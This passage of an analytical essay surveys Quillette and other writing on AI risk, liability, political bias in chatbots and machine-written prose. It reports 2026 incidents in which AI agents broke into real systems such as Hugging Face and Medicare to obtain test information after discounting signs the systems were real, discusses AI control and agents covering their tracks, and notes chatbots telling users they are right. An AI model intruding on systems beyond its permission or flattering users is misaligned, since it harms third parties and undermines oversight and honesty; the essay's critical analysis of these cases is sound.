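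The configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't explain why they carried on after seeing signs that the systems were real. Either a correct network setting or a more cautious model would have prevented the break-ins. It is therefore a mistake to treat security and alignment as rival explanations, and the cases are not evidence that either matters more.

Anthropic was also assessing its own products. Its finding that the models were reckless is fairly credible, because a company has little to gain from telling customers so. Its finding of no concealment is more convenient for the company, and four cases are too few to show that this will last. Still, the difference matters, because a reckless agent pursues a task that people gave it and ignores the harm, while the machine in the "race" ending of "AI 2027" has its own aims and hides them until it can win.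 The incidents are evidence that alignment is a practical problem in systems that companies already run, but they are not examples of that kind of scheming.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves take a middle position. They think known methods of AI control, which limit and monitor agents that may misbehave, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't consider control solved, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They would put additional money into control before alignment. They also want defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, because they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic.

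The two men also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. That inference is reasonable for the incidents people have found but weaker as a forecast, because an agent that covered its tracks well would be missing from the record. Their preference for control is persuasive for present systems, but someone who expects machines to become much better than people at finding weaknesses has reason to want both.

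### Kaplan on chatbots, agents and liability

Two weeks after Korman's essay, Quillette published Claire Lehmann's interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), dated 8 October. Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in artificial intelligence in 1979. He co-founded several technology companies, including Teknowledge, an early seller of programs that imitated expert judgement, and now teaches at Stanford about AI's social and economic effects. He called the public debate "a real clown show". He described the fear as one of AI systems coming alive, realising that people are exploiting them, rising up and deciding to eliminate humanity, which he dismissed as "complete and absolute nonsense".

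It probably is nonsense, but few of the specialists who worry about extinction predict it. Their argument, as in the dispute over Pinker's essays, is about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, whether or not they feel anything. The Hugging Face agents wanted information about a test, in the limited sense that they acted to get it, and that was enough for them to attack another company without resenting OpenAI. Kaplan's experience gives him authority on how often the industry has overpromised, but his argument is against a prediction that few of these specialists make.

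His distinction between chatbots and agents is more useful. He told Lehmann that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, because a chatbot only produces text and a person has to act on it. An agent can act on its own. The distinction gives people a reason to worry less about a disturbing conversation with a chatbot and more about what permissions a company has given an agent. It is less reassuring about the future, since the companies are now building and selling agents. Kaplan accepts that agents are different, and lists cybersecurity and product liability among the things people should actually worry about.

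Under product liability law, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes, often even if the injured person can't prove carelessness. The idea suits agents well in one respect, because OpenAI decides what its agents can reach and how closely anyone watches them, so it can usually prevent a break-in more cheaply than Medicare or Hugging Face can. A company that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them.

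The incidents of 2026 also show where that remedy falls short. Product liability generally covers products that a company has supplied to someone, but the Hugging Face agents were being tested inside OpenAI. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal is broader. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In the Medicare case, the damages might be too small to trouble a company of OpenAI's size, assuming the agent really saw no health records. Compensation would not necessarily have got the news to Canberra sooner either. A legal duty to report break-ins within a few days would address the twelve-week delay more directly.

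### Welsh on obeying the law

Sean Welsh, a frequent Quillette contributor and computer programmer with a doctorate in robot ethics, had proposed a different use of the law the year before. In *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh*, a Quillette podcast recorded on 4 July 2025, Zoe Booth asked him about alignment. He replied, "whose values?" Philosophers have argued about values for the whole history of their subject, he said, and much of the alignment debate is "window dressing for an ideological argument". He would tell an AI to obey the law of whatever country it is in. He reasoned that the law is already written down and should not be too hard for an AI to understand, since a language model had passed the bar exam two years earlier.

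Relying on the law is sensible because a legislature at least gives people who disagree about right and wrong a procedure for deciding. It also spares AI companies from choosing a moral philosophy for everyone. But the law permits a lot of bad behaviour, and a system working in several countries would have to follow conflicting rules.

Welsh's answer also doesn't address a second problem. Once people have chosen what an AI should obey, engineers still have to make it obey, and that work is part of alignment in the technical sense. A model's ability to state the law doesn't ensure that it will take care to follow it. Breaking into computers is illegal in most countries, and a model that can pass a law exam can presumably say so, yet Anthropic's models broke into real systems. They might have believed they were in a simulation, where the law would not apply, but the company found that they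 had discounted evidence to the contrary.

Welsh's other reason for calm was that robots lag behind software because common sense is hard for computers. He described a $250,000 robot that took 45 minutes to fold a basket of laundry. He also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, and said he could now write more software in a day than he once wrote in a week. The laundry example is relevant to Pinker's point that AI depends on people, but the limits of robots would not protect against an agent whose target is another computer.

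### Whether the companies mean it

Lehmann told Kaplan that the media had not been prepared for the stories coming out of a community in the San Francisco Bay Area, which she thought drew on "science fiction as opposed to engineering". She separately mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves calling for the industry to pace its work. Kaplan remarked that the people in the debate all had different interests. Neither of them alleged fraud, but other people did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to pace its work in a September essay, where he also asked for more outside observers. Franzen reported that Amodei also warned in the essay that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Anthropic sells the technology he was warning about, so people naturally ask what the company stands to gain from such warnings.

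A week after the interview, Alexander answered three versions of that suspicion, all of which he thought were clearly false. One is that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Another is that they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is that they want regulatory capture, in which frightened governments restrict AI to a few well-connected companies.

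Alexander first replied that people with no company to promote are just as worried. Besides the survey of researchers, he cited people who had given up money or position. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried. Counting Hinton as independent is a little generous, since he worked at Google until he began his campaign, but leaving was expensive for him.

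Alexander then turned to the company leaders' histories. In a 62-page debate about strategy in October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he was working outside the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI companies could cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that a coalition of laboratories might prevent an arms race. According to Hedley, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

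This is strong evidence that Amodei believes his warnings, and it makes it very unlikely that he invented them recently as a sales pitch. But self-interest may still play a larger part than Alexander allows. Amodei could sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his own company, and a belief he held in 2013 doesn't explain every choice he makes in 2026. The story about Brockman also shows that commercial motives were present at OpenAI from early on. Sincerity has no bearing on whether the warnings are correct. Lehmann's contrast with engineering is easier to reject, because Christiano and Pachocki are both technical researchers who helped build the systems they warn about.

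### Quillette pieces that take extinction seriously

Quillette essays that argue for fearing extinction are hard to find. A search by title turns up no Quillette review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One of Quillette's listing pages on AI summarises ten posts in a line each, and none plainly takes the book's side. The closest to the subject is an explainer on the power struggle inside OpenAI between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down. Another post says that denial is the first stage of grief but that "despair is also misplaced".

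An archive page of Quillette's science writing, apparently from around 2023, includes three more pieces on AI. The summary of one describes "great peril but also great potential" from AI. Another grants some valid concerns but calls a moratorium on AI misguided. A third warns that "incomprehensible intelligences" could dupe people, a danger that need not involve anyone's death.

One-line summaries can leave out a lot, and these pages cover only part of Quillette's output, so they can't show what share of its writers fear extinction. In their autumn 2026 pieces, Korman and Pinker criticize the case for that fear and present it mainly through passages they selected, such as Soares on nuclear weapons and the drones of "AI 2027". Korman would have had a harder time answering Christiano's argument that security has to come first because alignment may take more time than is available.

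## Essays on politics in AI research and in chatbots

Quillette published on AI before its writers took up the risk of human extinction, and some of the earlier disputes were about politics. In January 2021 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote *Beating Back Cancel Culture* for the magazine, about a dispute over the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the field's leading conference. In 2020 the organisers had started requiring every paper to include a section on its "broader impacts" on society. They also had an ethics board, and announced that they might reject a paper "regardless of scientific quality or contribution" if, for example, its methods or data reinforced unfair bias.

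Domingos called this an ideological litmus test. His best argument is against the rejection rule. Researchers disagree about which biases are unfair, so a board that rejects sound science for unfair bias has to take a side. He also objected that the requirement covered even obscure technical papers, whose authors could do little more than guess at the effects on society.

The impact section itself is easier to defend. Authors usually know better than anyone where their method fails, and once they publish it, other engineers may build it into products. One of Domingos's own examples supports the requirement. He mentions evidence, cited by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that commercial face recognition makes far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. An author who reports only the average error rate leaves out something a police force needs to know. An author can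 report the difference without accepting Gebru's explanation, which Domingos summarises as contamination by the biases of mostly white male programmers.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. Authors still state whether they have discussed possible harms to society, but they can say the question doesn't apply and explain why. This change largely resolves the complaint about obscure papers, but the argument about rejection still applies because the organisers kept ethics review.

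### The dispute and its lessons

Domingos criticised the policy in social media posts in early December 2020 and at first received plenty of support. Then a group of researchers attacked him. He doesn't name their leader, but describes her as an academic at the California Institute of Technology who also directed research at a large technology company. By his account, she called him a racist and a misogynist, urged NeurIPS to ban him, and posted the names of people who had liked or shared his criticisms, many of them junior researchers. His own department distanced itself from his position. The list turned many onlookers against her, and she apologised publicly and left Twitter. Dozens of computer scientists then signed a letter asking their professional society to oppose "repressive actions" against research and debate.

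This is one participant's story. Domingos quotes many of her insults but none of the posts that started the row, so readers can't judge how he had treated his opponents. Mind Matters' *How an AI Giant Beat Cancel Culture (You Can Too!)* retells the story sympathetically but adds no reporting. The list of names is the most serious charge, and the apology makes it more believable. The department's reaction fits his story less well, because he attributes it to the mob's pressure when his colleagues may simply have disagreed with him.

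Much of his advice is practical, such as finding allies before a crisis and putting a short account of the facts online. He also advises never apologising to a mob. His most questionable advice is to use the other side's tactics against them. He approved when investors and customers pressured his opponent's employer, and he had considered her job a weak point when he decided to take her on. He replies that cancellers punish people for their views, while he wants to stop bullying. The distinction is real, and publishing a list of junior colleagues to shame is bad conduct whatever one thinks of NeurIPS. But his critics also accused him of bad conduct, including sexism. If both sides may go to an opponent's employer whenever they think the behaviour is bad enough, the distinction won't protect much speech.

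Domingos writes of "holy writ" and heretics, a comparison with religion that other Quillette contributors had used against sociologists. He also presents the affair as proof that people can beat cancel culture. His side did defeat a person who had behaved badly, but nothing in his account suggests that it changed the policy he objected to. Her behaviour was also not evidence for or against the policy.

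### Google's Gemini images

Domingos also mentions a paper in which Gebru and her colleagues warned that large language models encourage a "hegemonic worldview" and so perpetuate bigotry. Three years later Quillette ran nearly the opposite complaint about Google's chatbot Gemini. In February 2024 Gemini drew popes, Vikings and German soldiers of the Second World War as black, and often as women. Google apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, according to The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* (2024).

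Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (March 2024) blamed Google's politics for the pictures Gemini generated of men in Nazi uniforms. The author reasoned that no unguided process would learn what the uniforms looked like and also conclude that the men in them looked African. Some of the text accompanying the pictures hinted that Gemini was secretly rewriting users' requests to ask for more diversity. The author concluded that somebody had built the behaviour in, and that nobody at Google had stopped it because of a culture in which employees feared making politically incorrect remarks or expected managers to ignore them. The author cited Google's dismissal of James Damore and its decision to drop Project Maven, a military AI contract, after staff complained.

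The argument about hidden instructions is convincing, but it doesn't prove the subtitle's claim that the failure was "deliberately engineered". A rule meant to diversify the people in pictures of doctors would also produce black Nazis if nobody limited it to suitable requests. Google probably intended the diversity but didn't consider how the rule would affect pictures of Nazis. The essay also notes that Gemini refused to draw the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is hard to blame on progressive staff. Anxiety at Google about giving offence would explain both the refusal and the diversity rule.

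Thao Phan read the episode very differently in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, for the Australian Academy of the Humanities. Phan also discussed Damore's memo, but as part of a culture war against diversity programmes in technology companies. In Phan's account, conservative commentators seized on technical inaccuracies as proof that a "woke" agenda had taken over Google. "Technical inaccuracies" is too mild if Gemini was rewriting requests, but Phan has a point that the commentators inferred too much from one broken feature.

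Elon Musk was among Google's loudest critics. In *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This*, Renée DiResta points out that Musk's own chatbot, Grok, later began bringing up South African politics unprompted. She says this imposed a political bias, which is what he had accused Google of doing.

### Giving chatbots political quizzes

The claim that chatbots in general favour the left has influenced US government policy. The Trump administration's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tries to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Much of the early evidence for the claim came from David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand.

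*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado 2024) gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. It put every question in a fresh conversation, listed the permitted answers and asked the chatbot to choose one. Another model sorted the replies. Most quizzes placed most chatbots left of centre. The Political Compass Test scores economic and social views from −10 to 10, with negative scores meaning left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one. The chatbots averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on social questions. The Nolan Test was the exception and classed most of the chatbots as centrist.

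Critics soon doubted that the quizzes measured anything stable. Normal Tech's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* put the 62 questions from another early paper directly to ChatGPT and found that GPT-4 often declined to give an opinion. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option. The answers changed again when the researchers reworded the questions or let the models reply at length. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could shift a model's score, and that politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, shifted it about as much as political text did. Reading formulae doesn't change a person's politics, so the test probably measures something different in models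 than it does in people.

The direction of the slant has proved more robust than the exact scores. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight smaller models with 300 sampled combinations of wording, language, answer format and similar choices. These choices changed the scores considerably, but most models still scored as left-wing and libertarian on average.

Rozado accepted that forced choices are unlike ordinary use, and in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado 2025) he added three other methods. He compared the phrases in chatbots' writing with those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, had a model judge whether the chatbots' policy proposals were left- or right-wing, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. All three methods showed a left-wing slant. He checked the first method on a million news articles, and the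 results agreed well with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. He admits that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". He used a small OpenAI model as the judge for the other two methods, and it may have a slant of its own.

### Quizzes and open questions compared

Two later tests show how much the method matters. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two quizzes to seven chatbots in late 2025 and nudged them up to five times when they refused to answer. In June 2026 Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post asked six models to answer more than two dozen political questions in no more than 30 words each. His *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul 2026) explains the method, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still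 lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each model.

| Chatbot or maker | Quizzes, late 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Left of centre | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | Furthest right of the seven | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude | Repeatedly refused | 43% |
| xAI's Grok | Moved right on one quiz, left of centre on the other | 40% |
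| Google's Gemini | Refused | 7% |

Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, is the clearest example of why quizzes shouldn't be trusted. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, and on one quiz the model scored in the most right-wing category. But when asked open questions, it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The two tests were months apart, so the model may have changed, but a difference that large suggests Gab had trained it to pick conservative options more than to argue for them.

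Gemini, the chatbot that Quillette had attacked two years earlier, was the most balanced, giving both sides in 93% of its answers. It was also the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory for its resources. Anthropic's spokesman said Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit probably does encourage one-sided answers, but Gemini had the same limit, which weakens this defence. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results for its model. The Decoder objected that on some topics a right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. That may excuse some one-sided answers, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college.

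Neither test measures how a chatbot responds over a long conversation. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger models lean slightly left on average, but chatbots also tend to tell users that they are right. A conservative who argues with one for an hour may therefore hear something quite different from its answer to a quiz. The slant can still influence people. When researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a neutral, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT, members of both parties moved towards the politics of the biased versions.

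### Where the slant comes from

Chatbots could pick up a political slant at two stages of training. A company first trains a base model to predict text, mostly from the internet. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk and others accuse of leaning left. The company then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so the model also picks up the tastes of the people who write and rate the answers.

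Rozado's results suggest that both stages matter and the second matters more. The base models he tested leaned left only mildly on three of his four methods and scored near the centre on the quizzes. The comparison is shaky, though, because base models often answered incoherently, and 42% of their replies in the 2024 study were unusable.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's politics. Rozado used modest amounts of political text to make one left-wing chatbot and one right-wing one. Musk did something similar in July 2025. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low fertility. His intervention was deliberate, but raters could produce an average slant across many companies' models without thinking about politics, by rewarding answers that sound kind and inoffensive. The Gemini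 essay is therefore a poor guide to chatbots in general, although it was reasonable to suspect hidden instructions in that case.

### Boudry on prose without an author

In Quillette's *Show Us the Prompts* (2026), published on 11 August, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry complains about writers who hide their prompts and pass off a machine's prose as their own. He begins with Petra De Sutter, the rector of Ghent University, who quoted Einstein in her inaugural speech. ChatGPT had invented the quotation, and she later gave up an honorary doctorate from the University of Amsterdam, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Rector Ghent University withdraws from UvA honorary doctorate after AI speech* (2026).

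Boudry thinks such embarrassments will become rarer as models improve. Tyler Cowen predicts that soon hardly any readers will mind if a machine wrote what they are reading, and the writer Richard Hanania says the author's identity shouldn't matter. Boudry enjoys poems and jokes that he knows a machine wrote, but he loses interest in an argument when he finds out that nobody made it. He explains this with the principle of charity, the habit of assuming that a writer means something sensible and working to find it. He argues that machine prose exploits that effort, because a reader has to go through it slowly to notice that there is "nobody home".

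Cowen and Hanania's reply is good when an argument is complete on the page, since its logic is the same whoever wrote it. But readers of most essays also have to take facts on trust. Boudry describes a viral essay on the Islamisation of France that impressed him until he suspected that a machine had written it. He asked Claude to check the essay, and Claude reported many small distortions. He admits in his newsletter that he didn't verify each one, so he was partly trusting Claude's report.

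His remedy is for writers to publish their prompts, the instructions they gave the AI. Readers could then see from a detailed prompt that the author had done some thinking, and skip a piece generated from a single line. Others have made the same request, and *Just posting some prompts* was written to comply with it after its author noticed that hardly anyone did. The practice would be hard to enforce, since a writer willing to hide the AI's role could also tidy up the prompt or invent a better one.

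Detection software offers only a partial check. Boudry relies on Pangram, whose maker claims it mistakes human writing for AI once in 10,000 long texts. Some academics say it discriminates against non-native speakers of English, but *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, finds no solid evidence for this claim and cites audits that contradict it. Even a perfect detector couldn't tell whether an author had given a machine pages of original argument or typed a single sentence.

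Boudry uses Claude to proofread his drafts and has published whole pieces that it wrote, with a disclosure. Besides the essay on France, he makes the same complaint about a viral satire of pro-Palestinian activists that matched his views and that Pangram classed as entirely machine-written.
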